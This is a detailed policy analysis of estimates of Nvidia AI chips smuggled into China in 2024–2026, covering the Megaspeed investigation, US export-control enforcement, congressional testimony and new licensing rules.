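| Li Ming, Singapore | 5,600 | 5,600 |
| Three broker deals reported in 2024 | 9,200 | 9,200 |
| Hao Global, ALX, Janford and two small cases | 3,800 | 3,500 |
| Total given by Epoch AI (rows are rounded) | 157,000 | 282,000 |

Supermicro and Megaspeed make up almost 90 percent of the total. The Supermicro row counts all $2.5 billion worth of servers that Company-1 bought as diverted. The Megaspeed row is the number of chips the company had imported minus the number Nvidia found at its sites. A missing chip is weaker evidence of diversion than an alleged shipment, because it could be in another warehouse or in a data centre that nobody visited.

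Epoch AI then discounts the claims, assuming that $1.25 billion to $2.5 billion worth of the Supermicro servers went to China. The indictment partly supports the lower figure, since it says that "most of the servers" ordered at the defendants' direction were diverted. For Megaspeed, the range is zero to 50,000 chips. The midpoints of these two ranges come to about 106,000 and 55,000 H100e, and the other cases add about 30,000, for a total of 191,000. Epoch AI also assumes that the reports as a whole are about 80 percent accurate, which reduces the total to 153,000.

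The last step is to divide by the detection rate, the share of smuggled capacity that investigators or journalists learn of. If they learn of a quarter, the true total is four times the known amount, or about 610,000 H100e. At that rate, Epoch AI's median diversion estimate of 530,000 implies that about 130,000 H100e remained after the discounts, so its simulation evidently applies slightly larger discounts than these midpoints.

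Epoch AI's main text gives a 90 percent range of 10 to 80 percent for the detection rate, while a footnote gives 10 to 60 percent. Both have a median of about 25 percent. The table below shows the total at each of these rates, calculated by hand. The third column leaves out Megaspeed. The fourth also leaves out Megaspeed and, for the Supermicro case, counts only the $510 million of servers that prosecutors have explicitly valued as diverted.

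| Detection rate | All cases, discounted (H100e) | Without Megaspeed | Without Megaspeed, Supermicro at $510 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,530,000 | 1,090,000 | 470,000 |
| 25% | 610,000 | 435,000 | 190,000 |
| 60% | 255,000 | 180,000 | 80,000 |
| 80% | 190,000 | 135,000 | 60,000 |

The discrepancy between the text and the footnote changes only the low end of the estimate, from 255,000 to 190,000. The choice between a 10 percent and a 60 percent rate changes the total sixfold. At a 25 percent rate, doubts about the two large cases could lower the total by more than two-thirds.

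Epoch AI based its median detection rate partly on estimates that authorities detect about 25 percent of tax evasion and about 33 percent of corporate fraud. It thinks the rate for chips should be higher than for drugs, because a smuggler who is caught once leaves records of earlier shipments. This is reasonable, and the Supermicro indictment covers two years of purchases. But tax officials can estimate how much evasion they miss by auditing a random sample of all returns, while BIS has no comparable list of chips to sample. On the other hand, a trade in which a few companies buy thousands of servers may be easier to discover than millions of small tax frauds. Neither comparison establishes the rate for chips to within a factor of two.

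A fixed detection rate also makes the estimate jump whenever a large case becomes public. Without Supermicro, the same method would have given about 270,000 H100e. Adding the case more than doubles the result, although the indictment didn't change how many chips were in China. Before March 2026 those servers were part of the undetected share, so finding them should have raised the estimated detection rate as well as the number of known chips. Keeping the rate fixed will tend to make the estimate too high after a large discovery and too low before one.

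### The second method: sales inside China

Epoch AI's resale estimate adapts the CNAS method. It keeps the range of 38 to 150 dealers for 2024 and widens it to 20 to 200 for 2025, when reporters published fewer counts. It also allows for much larger sellers during the H20 ban, such as the Anhui firm Gate of the Era, with annual sales of up to about 40,000 chips.

Each run of the CNAS model applies a single average to all dealers. Epoch AI lets dealers differ, so a run can include a few very large sellers, which raises the total. It also assumes that 82 percent of smuggled chips pass through dealers whom journalists could find, and that buyers arrange the rest themselves. Dividing the hand-calculated 118,000 chips for 2024 by 0.82 gives about 144,000. Over both years, the median resale estimate is 700,000 H100e, with a 90 percent interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

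Epoch AI then averages random draws from the two sides, giving more weight to diversion. The combined median is 660,000, which is closer to 700,000 than to the diversion figure of 530,000 despite that weighting. This happens because both distributions have a long upper tail, so one very large draw pulls up the average even when the other draw is ordinary.

Averaging also raises the low end of the interval to 290,000, above the low end of either side (180,000 and 230,000). That would be justified if the two sides' errors were independent, but both sides draw on some of the same reporting, so the true uncertainty is probably wider. Epoch AI calls it "almost certain" that more than 300,000 H100e reached China, but a lognormal curve fitted to its diversion figures alone leaves roughly a one in five chance of a lower total.

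### The estimates by year

This comparison, with 90 percent intervals in brackets, comes from Epoch AI. The first column of figures combines the CNAS estimate for 2024 with ChinaTalk's for 2025.

| | Grunewald and Fist (2024), ChinaTalk (2025) | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) |
| Chips, 2025 | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) |
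| Chips, both years | 378,000 (191,000–1,012,000) | 466,000 (211,000–1,086,000) |
| H100e, 2024 | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| H100e, 2025 | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1,289,000) |
| H100e, both years | 452,000 (194,000–1,300,000) | 663,000 (294,000–1,593,000) |

The median for both years combined isn't the sum of the two yearly medians, because medians of skewed distributions generally don't add. The discrepancy in ChinaTalk's H100e total instead arises because its article counted the 2024 chips as 140,000 H100e, while Epoch AI's table converts them to 103,000.

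The estimates differ by about 23 percent in chips and 47 percent in H100e. The gap is larger in H100e mostly because the estimates assume different mixes of chips. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes 83 percent of smuggled chips were Hoppers, against 67 percent in the CNAS model. For 2025, it assumes about half were Blackwells, which makes the average smuggled chip worth 1.7 H100e, against 1.4 in ChinaTalk's model. The Supermicro indictment and the Financial Times' reporting support a large Blackwell share, although neither gives a breakdown for the whole trade.

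### Smuggled chips as a share of China's capacity

Grunewald and Fist estimate that smuggled chips made up 6 percent of the inference capacity and 10 percent of the training capacity that China acquired in 2024. Epoch AI estimates a share of about a third. The figures are compatible because they measure different things.

The CNAS percentages cover only purchases made in 2024, when legal purchases were high. Grunewald and Fist rely on a report that Nvidia shipped 1 million H20s to China that year. They also estimate that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, could build between 750,000 and 1.125 million Ascend 910C chips from parts TSMC had made. Epoch AI's share covers all the AI chips in China at the end of 2025, after the H20 ban and a year of Blackwell smuggling.

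The CNAS percentages also adjust for how well each chip suits the work. In raw speed, an H20 is worth about 0.15 H100e. For inference, Grunewald and Fist assume that developers can use 80 percent of an H20's speed but only 12 percent of an H100's, because the H20 has a lot of memory bandwidth for its processing power. One H20 therefore counts as much as one H100 (0.15 × 80 = 12). For training, they assume 60 percent for the H20 and 40 percent for the H100, which makes an H20 worth a little over a fifth of an H100.

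These assumptions roughly reproduce the published shares. The midpoint of the Ascend range is worth about 720,000 H100e, at about 0.77 H100e per chip. For inference, smuggled chips make up 140,000 of a total of 140,000 + 1,000,000 (H20s) + 720,000 (Ascends), or 7.5 percent. For training, the H20s count as only 225,000, which raises the smuggled share to 13 percent. Grunewald and Fist also include Ascends made by the Chinese manufacturer SMIC, which would bring both results closer to the published 6 and 10 percent. Their intervals are very wide, at 1 to 30 percent for inference and 1 to 40 percent for training.

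Epoch AI measures H100 equivalents (H100e) by raw speed. Its figures imply that China had about 1.2 million H100e from legal imports and domestic production, so 660,000 smuggled H100e would be 35 percent of the total, or about 19 percent at the low end of the interval and 57 percent at the high end. The choice of unit matters a lot for inference. ChinaTalk counts about 1.5 million H20s sold to China, worth 224,000 H100e in raw speed. If each H20 ran models as well as an H100, as CNAS assumes, the smuggled share of China's inference capacity would fall from about a third to about a fifth.

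The smuggled share is smaller still if the total includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. ChinaTalk estimates 460,000 H100e of legal imports, 904,000 of domestic chips, 452,000 of smuggled chips and about 1 million rented abroad. Smuggled chips are then 25 percent of the capacity inside China and 16 percent of everything that Chinese companies can use. In November 2026, ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* put the rented share at two-fifths. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimated that smuggled and rented chips together made up almost half, close to the share in ChinaTalk's breakdown.

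A second ChinaTalk article, by Nick Corvino, also arrived at about 2.8 million H100e, by estimating what Chinese companies would need to train and serve their models. The agreement gives some support to the overall total but little evidence of how much was smuggled, because the total would still be well inside ChinaTalk's interval of 1.8 million to 4.8 million if the smuggled part were zero or twice as large.

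All these shares are calculated from the chips' rated speeds. Chinese chips may perform worse than their specifications suggest, and their software is less mature. According to Grunewald and Fist, only two of 22 notable Chinese models built by 2025 with known hardware were trained on Chinese chips. Smuggled chips may therefore contribute more than their share to China's best models, if buyers can keep them running without Nvidia's support.

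### How independent the estimates are

The agreement among the three models is less reassuring because they share evidence. ChinaTalk took its 2024 figure from CNAS, and the resale side of Epoch AI's model uses the CNAS ranges for dealers and sales, so the Wall Street Journal's count of about 70 sellers influences all three. The main new evidence is the diversion side of Epoch AI's model, whose result depends on the detection rate and two cases.

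The servers that the Financial Times saw on sale in 2025 may well include some of those in the Supermicro case, as Epoch AI acknowledges. This double counting can't inflate the total, because Epoch AI averages its diversion and resale estimates instead of adding them. Within the diversion table, a broker's chips from 2024 might also be counted under one of the companies that bought them, but the three broker deals make up only about 3 percent of the total. On the resale side, a chip that passes from a wholesaler to a retailer can be counted in the sales of both, and correcting for that could change the estimate substantially.

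The Financial Times' investigation offers a rough check on Epoch AI's estimate for 2025, which averages 120,000 H100e a quarter. Epoch AI converts the $1 billion in reported sales into about 24,000 chips, or 44,000 H100e, over three months, so the reporters would have found about a third of a typical quarter's trade. That seems plausible for an investigation with access to dozens of contracts, and less so if the annual total were several times higher.

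Prices are also consistent with a sizeable trade. Grunewald and Fist note that press reports from 2024 did not show smuggled chips costing much more than legal ones in the United States, and that delivery took weeks. Even the large 2024 shipment from Hong Kong seems to have cost only about double the server maker's price. If only a few thousand chips had reached China each year, Chinese companies competing for them would presumably have paid far more.

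Cases that surfaced after April 2026 have added little hard evidence. Earthmade's alleged shipments would add only about 3 percent to Epoch AI's case total. That is slow progress if several hundred thousand H100e were still undetected in April, but it doesn't refute the estimate. The Earthmade indictment came about two years after the alleged purchases, so indictments over chips smuggled in 2025 may not arrive until 2027 or 2028.

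### Nvidia's denials

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" and argued that servers weighing "nearly two tons" are easy to track, according to Quartz. He also called such reports "tall tales", according to an opinion piece in CyberScoop. But Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department under secretary in charge of export controls, told lawmakers, "It's happening. It's a fact." In December 2025 The Information reported that DeepSeek had used thousands of chips taken apart abroad and brought into China. Nvidia told the outlet that it had seen no evidence of such smuggling and found the claim "far-fetched", according to HeadTopics' *Nvidia AI Chips Still Reach China Despite US Export Controls*.

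The company's account deserves some credence, since it knows more than anyone else about who bought its chips and who asks for repairs. It also had a strong commercial reason to play down smuggling while it lobbied for permission to sell to China. The argument about weight applies to full racks of 72 chips, but most of the cases concern eight-chip servers, which a few people can lift. In November 2026, Bloomberg traced even a full rack to a site in China.

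Huang's broad claim no longer holds, because Hao Global and Sun, the broker in the Supermicro case, have both pleaded guilty. A narrower claim, that diversion is small compared with Nvidia's sales, could still be true. Even Epoch AI's median estimate is only about 3 percent of the world's AI computing capacity. According to DIGITIMES, Nvidia did not directly address the scale of the black market when it responded to reports about it in July 2025. Nvidia does not seem to have published its own estimate.

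### Newer figures, and 2026

None of the three models covers 2026. Epoch AI was unsure whether smuggling was rising or falling that year, because the Supermicro arrests might have disrupted supply and the US had loosened some controls, at least on paper. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, has used a figure of 276,000 chips for the year, or 4 percent of planned US output, according to Expansión's *Contrabando de chips genera daños de hasta 2,500 mdd* (2026). The figure is an assumption, which the article links to the CNAS estimate for 2024, and it doesn't appear to be based on new evidence of smuggling.

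In testimony, Feith cited the institute's estimate of 6.89 million B300-equivalents for US production, so the assumed 4 percent is 276,000. A B300 is worth about 2.3 to 2.5 H100e, which makes this some 630,000 to 690,000 H100e in one year, as much as Epoch AI's median estimate for all previous years combined. The institute calculated that with no smuggling and no US exports to China, the United States would obtain 31 times as much AI computing power as China in 2026. That would leave China with at most 222,000 B300-equivalents, so smuggling at the assumed rate would more than double its supply.

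Expansión, citing the Financial Times, reported in July that black-market prices had doubled in recent months, which suggests that the market had tightened. Better enforcement could have caused the increase, but so could growing demand from Chinese AI companies.

Much larger totals began to circulate in November 2026, during the controversy over Megaspeed. In *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China's most powerful AI models*, Fernholz attributes to Epoch AI an estimate that about two million advanced chips entered China through concealed routes in 2024 and 2025. That is more than four times the median in Epoch AI's April report and well above the top of its interval, so the difference needs an explanation before anyone relies on the new figure. The same article puts Malaysia's imports of Nvidia chips over those two years at 275,000. Malaysia appears as a transit country in nearly every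 case, but even if it had sent every one of those chips on to China, most of the two million would have had to arrive by other routes.

The article also describes an analysis by Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, who found signs of training on Blackwell chips in the published weights of DeepSeek's V4 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 models. Training in a rented data centre in Malaysia would leave the same signs, so they can't show where the chips were.

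According to DonanımHaber's *Jensen Huang'ın ayrılışında Çin'e kaçırılan milyarlarca dolarlık çiplerin etkisi olabilir*, The Information reported a claim that a Megaspeed executive had helped move about 240,000 chips worth $7.5 billion to China. That would be almost five times the number in Epoch AI's table. The claim is unproven, and Megaspeed is known to have imported only about 136,000 chips by November 2025, so the rest would have had to come later or through other buyers. The Commerce Department added Megaspeed to the Entity List in November 2026 over diversion concerns (Shilov, 2026, *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*), a step that doesn't require proof that any particular chip reached China.

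The semiconductor consultancy SemiAnalysis has made the most serious of the new claims. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) write in *No Red Flags* that the firm's data shows more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips in China. The number of chips depends on whether that figure covers only the chips or whole servers. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs* divides it by the power rating of the chips alone and gets 1.5 million B200s or 2.1 million H200s. Counting whole servers gives a lower number. Nvidia rates its eight-chip H100 server at up to 10.2 kilowatts, which would make 1.5 gigawatts about 1.2 million H100s.

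These readings range from about 1.2 million to more than 3.5 million H100e. Only the lowest falls within Epoch AI's interval, which covers a period ending a year earlier. SemiAnalysis tracks where Nvidia's production goes, so its figure doesn't depend on a count of Shenzhen dealers or an assumed detection rate. According to Tom's Hardware, it also says the Commerce Department has reached a similar conclusion. But SemiAnalysis has not disclosed the number of chips or the split between generations, and outsiders can't test its model as they can Epoch AI's. Its claim is still a reason to give more weight to the upper half of Epoch AI's range than to the lower half.

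## September 2024 to December 2026: Commerce Department inspections, Megaspeed and new licensing rules

The Commerce Department needs much less evidence to act than prosecutors need for a criminal conviction. Its export bureau, BIS, can inspect a foreign buyer, require a licence for sales to a particular customer or blacklist a company without going to court. Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips, has been the hardest test of these powers so far. Commerce began investigating the company in 2024 but did not blacklist it until 23 November 2026. Four days earlier, BIS had begun requiring licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia and three other countries.

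### Powers that don't need a court

BIS officers have no police powers abroad, so they need permission from the host government and the buyer to carry out an end-use check. BIS carried out one at Megaspeed in June 2025 and another that December in the Supermicro case, where two brokers had allegedly prepared dummy servers for the visit. Nobody outside the government knows how many other checks involved AI chips. In November 2026 Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, demanded the results of all such checks in Asia and asked whether Commerce had cancelled any, according to *House Foreign Affairs Is Pulling on a Thread* (2026), an article on the conservative news site RedState.

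BIS can also notify a company, through an "is informed" letter, that it now needs a licence for a certain product, buyer or destination. The letter takes effect at once, without a public rule, but binds only the company that receives it. BIS used one in August 2022 to stop Nvidia selling A100s and H100s to China, about six weeks before the first chip rule, and the government's April 2025 notice about the H20 worked in much the same way. Letters to Nvidia and the main server makers could have put sales to Megaspeed under licence within days. No such letters have become public.

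An Entity List entry binds every exporter, and a committee of officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, joined by the Treasury where appropriate, decides which companies to list. The committee can add a company by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2024), the US government's official journal. In March 2025 Commerce added 11 organisations in China and one in Taiwan, accusing them of developing AI, supercomputers and AI chips for customers close to China's military. They included subsidiaries of Inspur, a large Chinese technology group, according to Space Daily's *US imposes trade restrictions on dozens of entities with eye on China*. Such listings target the final user, but a smuggler can replace a listed pass-through company with a new one in a few weeks.

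A denial order is harsher because it bars a person or company from taking any part in exports of US-controlled goods. BIS can issue a temporary one, usually for 180 days, without first hearing the other side. It has used these orders against airlines that serve Russia and Iran, but doesn't seem to have announced one over AI chips.

The Commerce Department also does not seem to have fined anyone for diverting AI chips. Its large recent settlements were with Applied Materials, which makes chip-making equipment, for $252 million, and Cadence Design Systems, which sells chip-design software, for $95 million. David Peters, the assistant secretary for export enforcement, cited both at a congressional hearing described in *US warns of AI chip smuggling fueling China’s military push*. He suggested that penalties could start at four times the value of the unlawful transaction, which is double the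 current maximum for a large sale.

Peters put BIS's funding at about $191 million, less than the roughly $278 million it collected in penalties, forfeitures and restitution in the 2025 financial year. Sydney Kamlager-Dove, a Democratic member of the panel, said that BIS had only 11 export control officers abroad to conduct end-use checks. They cover the whole world and every kind of controlled product, so only a few can be working in South-East Asia. If BIS still carries out about 1,000 checks a year, as it did in 2021, that is about 90 per officer, though agents travelling from the United States do some of them. Peters agreed that more money would mean more agents, analysts and overseas officers.

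### Megaspeed's missing chips

Megaspeed grew out of a Chinese gaming company with ties to the state. It was called 7Road International before it separated from the gaming business and took a new name in Singapore, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling*, and it soon became Nvidia's largest buyer in South-East Asia. The separation matters legally because the 2023 licence requirement applies to companies with a Chinese parent.

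By November 2025 Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, according to customs records, while Nvidia staff had catalogued about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI's case table lists the remaining 50,000 as possibly diverted.

The gap could have several innocent explanations. Nvidia's staff may not have visited every site, or some machines may have been in storage awaiting installation. Megaspeed could have resold some to other companies in the region. The same server can also appear twice in customs records if it enters one country and then moves to another, and Singapore's investigators say the companies they are examining sent servers through Singapore to Malaysia. Alternatively, Megaspeed or a buyer may have shipped the missing chips to China.

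The innocent explanations become less convincing the longer the gap lasts. At eight chips per server, 50,000 chips would fill 6,250 servers, which would cost nearly $1.9 billion at roughly $300,000 each. Few companies would leave that much equipment in boxes for long. If the servers were running, they would draw tens of megawatts, and a data centre of that size is hard to overlook. Megaspeed could settle most of the question by showing inspectors where the chips are, but it doesn't seem to have done so publicly.

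BIS wouldn't need a large staff to test this either. An inspector could pick ten serial numbers at random from the sales records and ask to see those machines. If only 86,000 of 136,000 chips were present, the chance of finding all ten would be about 1 in 100. The inspector would also have to switch the machines on, because smugglers have moved labels before, and would need a reliable list of what the company bought.

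Evidence that particular machines reached China has begun to appear, but it covers only a tiny part of the gap. In November 2026, Bloomberg traced a rack of 72 chips, about one seven-hundredth of 50,000, to a Chinese site tied to Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former chief executive. The manufacturer said the rack had gone to a Malaysian customer as a sample.

Megaspeed says it runs a lawful business and complies with US export controls. Nvidia long said it had found no evidence of diversion. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators in December 2026 that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips and wanted "to get to the bottom of this", according to *Nvidia CEO says company's responsibility is to 'comply fully' with US policy* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

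### Two years from investigation to blacklist

On 16 November 2026 the Commerce and Justice departments published a joint account of the investigation, which The Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) summarises. Commerce opened the case in 2024, after its own monitoring for possible chip diversion found suspicious activity. In May 2025 its investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, BIS agents and Singapore officials visited the company and interviewed Alice Huang, and Nvidia put Megaspeed on its internal "no sell" list. The Justice Department then took the lead. The two departments said prosecutors had charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations, but they announced no charges against Megaspeed.

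Neither department has said what the June check found. According to RedState, it took place at a Megaspeed facility in Singapore. If most of the servers had gone on to Malaysia, the agents could have reviewed documents and questioned the chief executive in Singapore, but they could not have counted those servers.

Singapore's home affairs ministry said in a statement on 12 November 2026, reported by The Straits Times, that Singapore had learned of the Americans' interest in Megaspeed from that visit, on 24 June. Singapore had started its own investigation four months before the visit. Police impounded Alice Huang's passport for eight months. They found too little evidence to prosecute her over the server declarations but concluded that she had given inaccurate information to play down her role at the company. They gave her a stern warning and barred her from returning to Singapore. Investigations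 of Megaspeed and six other people continue, and none of the six has been in Singapore since the investigations began.

The ministry's statement doesn't clear Megaspeed of diversion, because the police case depended on foreign records of where the servers went. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, confirmed after the US blacklisting that the investigation was still open, according to The News International's *Singapore doubles down on Megaspeed investigation* (2026).

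In the summer of 2025 Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, contacted Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, and then approached the American investigators himself. Kessler had given him permission to speak to them, according to a House committee's summary of Teter's testimony described in The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* (2026). The investigators told Teter that sharing information about an open case would be "highly unusual". RedState's *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026), citing The New York Times, reports that the Justice Department later asked the agents to pause their work.

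A pause can be routine when prosecutors take over a case, because they don't want two teams questioning the same witnesses. Kessler's permission is harder to explain, because Nvidia was the source of both the chips and the sales records, and investigators had to examine its conduct too. Commerce says its agents followed procedure.

The "no sell" list was a weak substitute for a government listing. It applies to Nvidia's own sales, but a server maker or distributor that already holds the chips may not know about it. Chris McGuire, a former White House official who worked on export controls, says Megaspeed kept buying chips after Nvidia put it on the list. An Entity List entry in June 2025 would have made it illegal for any seller to make those sales without a licence.

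Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained on 13 November 2026 that his department and others had pressed for months to blacklist Megaspeed. Commerce "has the pen", he said, according to Townhall's *Howard Lutnick Agrees to Testify on NVIDIA* (2026). Commerce chairs the committee, but a majority of members could in principle have outvoted it and listed the company. No public evidence shows whether the committee voted. Investigators sometimes prefer not to list a suspect company to avoid alerting it, but that reason mostly ceased to apply in June 2025, when BIS agents met Megaspeed's chief executive.

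The listing of 23 November covers Megaspeed and six linked companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, the first companies Commerce had added to the list since October 2025. The six include Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary Speedmatrix and Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology group Alibaba. Apex lent Megaspeed money through Speedmatrix in 2024, and Speedmatrix pledged its entire business as collateral, according to the Reuters report *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). Alibaba called the listing of Apex "erroneous" and said Apex had never diverted restricted chips.

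Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026) reports that officials will now refuse licences for the seven companies by default. McGuire argues that this will barely affect Megaspeed's access to Nvidia chips, because TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan and Commerce left out Footnote 4, a designation that extends a listing to more foreign-made goods. Shilov replies that a separate rule already brings advanced chips under US control wherever they are made. That seems right for the H100 and anything faster, so the omission probably matters only for weaker chips. The listing also leaves chips already delivered in place, which is a bigger limitation.

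### What Nvidia told Congress

Jensen Huang resigned as head of Nvidia on 12 November 2026 after reports of an undisclosed relationship with Alice Huang, the former chief executive of a customer his staff had to vet. Nvidia's board reinstated him on 23 November. Some US officials suspect Alice Huang of working for Chinese intelligence, which China denies. Attorney General Todd Blanche said in November that the Justice Department had reached no conclusion.

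On 1 December, Huang answered questions under oath from leaders of two House committees for nearly 12 hours in a closed session. The committees have not released the transcript, so public accounts depend on what the lawmakers chose to repeat. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee, said Huang acknowledged that some American AI chips had reached China in breach of the rules, which he had previously denied. Meeks added that Huang did not specifically say the chips were Nvidia's, according to WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026). An opinion piece in The Business Times, *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*, goes further than Meeks's account and reports that Huang conceded Nvidia chips had reached China.

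Mast said Huang most often answered that he did not recall or did not know. Huang also told the committees that he had regularly deleted messages, including some with President Trump, but would now keep them. The deletions could matter a good deal in an export case because messages are often the best evidence of what someone knew.

Teter gave his own closed interview the next day, and lawmakers found him better informed than his chief executive. Huang had described Teter as the person in charge of export compliance, but Teter said that it "really wasn't him", according to Meeks, whom Reuters quotes in *Nvidia's top lawyer contradicts CEO Huang in interview, US lawmakers say* (2026). Meeks concluded that nobody was really in charge. If so, Nvidia had no senior official clearly responsible for stopping a suspicious sale, though this is one politician's summary of unpublished testimony.

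The Senate Banking Committee questioned Huang in public on 3 December. In his opening statement, as reported by Global Times, he said he believed Nvidia had never supplied restricted chips to a buyer it thought was passing them to China or planning to. Export law sets a broader test, under which awareness of a high probability also counts as knowledge. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused him of lying when he said he had counted every one of Megaspeed's chips, "unless he counted with his eyes closed", according to Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*. A count that found 86,000 chips could be accurate and still leave 50,000 missing, because the dispute is over how many there should have been.

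Huang told the senators that Nvidia had created the posts of chief compliance officer and vice president of global intelligence, and that its board now had a committee on national security and export controls. He also cited Fleet Intelligence, a new technology meant to help detect smuggling. Depending on what it records, it could show whether machines are running where the buyer said they would be, but a buyer in China has good reason to stop a smuggled server from reporting to Nvidia.

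The Commerce Department has yet to give its own account. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, agreed to testify to the Senate committee, withdrew on 1 December and changed his mind within hours, after senators threatened to subpoena him. *Lutnick reschedules Senate testimony, which now will be behind closed doors* (Lotz, 2026) reported a private session, but by 4 December Lutnick had agreed to a public hearing on 17 December, according to *Lutnick Agrees to Public Testimony on Nvidia Chips* (Faisal, 2026). The House Foreign Affairs Committee had asked Kessler to appear on 3 December, according to *House Chairs Set Nov. 13 Deadline for Huang, Nvidia Counsel* (The Vanguard USA, 2026), but there is no sign that he did.

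### Legal H200 sales

While Commerce was investigating smuggled chips, the administration opened a legal route for some of the same models. On 8 December 2025, President Trump said Nvidia could sell H200s to vetted customers in China, with the government taking 25 percent of the revenue. BIS wrote the policy into a rule in January 2026. Officials now review applications case by case for chips up to roughly the H200's performance, but by default they still refuse applications for faster chips such as the B200.

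Under the rule, the exporter must certify that the sales won't leave American customers short, and the total computing power of a product shipped to China may not exceed half of what the exporter ships to US customers. Buyers must have procedures for screening their own customers. An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips before they go to China. Because the chips pass through the country for testing, the government can collect its 25 percent as an import duty.

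According to the House committee's summary, Commerce showed Nvidia its proposed conditions in early 2026, and Nvidia collected edits from the Chinese buyers Alibaba and ByteDance, and perhaps from others. Kessler then asked Teter to present the buyers' views on a call with US agencies. It isn't known whether the final conditions included any of the edits. Although regulators often consult the companies they regulate, these comments came from buyers whose conduct the conditions were meant to restrict, through a seller that wanted the sales.

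From December 2025 to May 2026, the administration approved shipments of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies. There seems to be no public count of how many the two companies delivered, and Warren apparently counted approvals as sales when she said Nvidia "sold nearly a million advanced chips". Reuters' account of the figure doesn't break it down by model. If every approved chip were an H200, which has the same rated speed as an H100, the total would be about 900,000 H100e, more than Epoch AI's median estimate for everything smuggled by the end of 2025. If they were all H20s, the total would be only about 135,000 H100e.

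Critics in Congress objected to the sales themselves. Days after Trump's announcement, John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House China committee, wrote to Lutnick that total computing power, rather than the efficiency of each chip, would drive progress in AI. He also wrote that Huawei's apparent gains, part of the case for allowing H200 sales, came from a chip obtained illegally through shell companies, according to The Straits Times' *US lawmaker demands details on Trump’s decision to sell Nvidia H200 chips*.

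Legal sales should reduce demand for smuggled Hopper chips, since buyers seemed to treat smuggled and legal chips as partial substitutes when the H20 returned in 2025. But legal sales also make smuggled chips harder to identify, because an H200 in a Chinese data centre is no longer suspicious in itself and investigators have to match its serial number to a licence. Chips can also change hands after a lawful delivery. Reuters reported that a Chinese university with deep ties to the military bought H200s in October 2026 although it was on a US export blacklist. Legal sales probably affect Blackwell smuggling the least, because no legal supply competes with it.

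### Licences for five countries

Until November 2026, a company in Singapore or Malaysia with no Chinese parent could buy Nvidia's best chips without US government review. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule would have ended that in May 2025, but BIS announced that month that it would not enforce the rule. A new BIS rule took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, or to transfer them between holders within those countries, according to a law-firm summary in the National Law Review (2026). MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* notes that BIS credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing and directing the new rule. This is unusual for a Commerce regulation and fits Bessent's complaint.

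The licence requirement lets officials ask, before a sale, who owns the buyer and where it will put the machines. Inspections take place after the sale, so an inspector who found the dummy servers in the Supermicro case could not have brought back the real ones, which had left months earlier.

It also makes cases easier to prove. Previously, prosecutors had to prove both the onward route to China and what the exporter knew about it. Now, sending H100s to a Malaysian buyer without a licence can be an offence even if the chips never leave Malaysia, although a criminal case still requires proof that the defendant acted willfully. The licence requirement also covers transfers within a country, so a resale like the one alleged in Singapore, where two companies bought 917 servers from the original purchaser, would need its own licence if the servers contained covered chips.

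Large parts of the known trade would have fallen under the rule. Megaspeed and Aperia are Singapore companies, and the unnamed customer in the Supermicro case was reportedly Thai. In the Keelung case, 50 of the 74 servers that allegedly reached China went through Indonesia. The other 24 went directly to China or through Japan, which is not on the list. A destination requirement also would not stop a shipper who declares GPUs as "adapters", as one allegedly did in the Houston case.

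The exporter needs no licence if the final recipient has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States, as long as the exporter reports its shipments each month. This exemption spares Microsoft or Google from applying for a licence for every data centre they equip in Malaysia, and it lets officials concentrate on riskier buyers. But all four reseller cases of 2025 and 2026 involved small American companies. A smuggler could set up an American parent for a Malaysian subsidiary and claim the exemption, unless the seller or BIS looks closely at who controls the parent.

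The monthly reports should help with that. They list the parties, their ultimate parents, the destination, the product, the quantity and the date. BIS has never had a regular record of this kind for these countries, and analysts could use it to spot an unknown company that suddenly buys hundreds of servers. But the National Law Review's summary of the required details does not mention serial numbers. Without them, an inspector can check a total but can't tell whether a machine found in Shanghai is one that an exporter reported sending to Johor.

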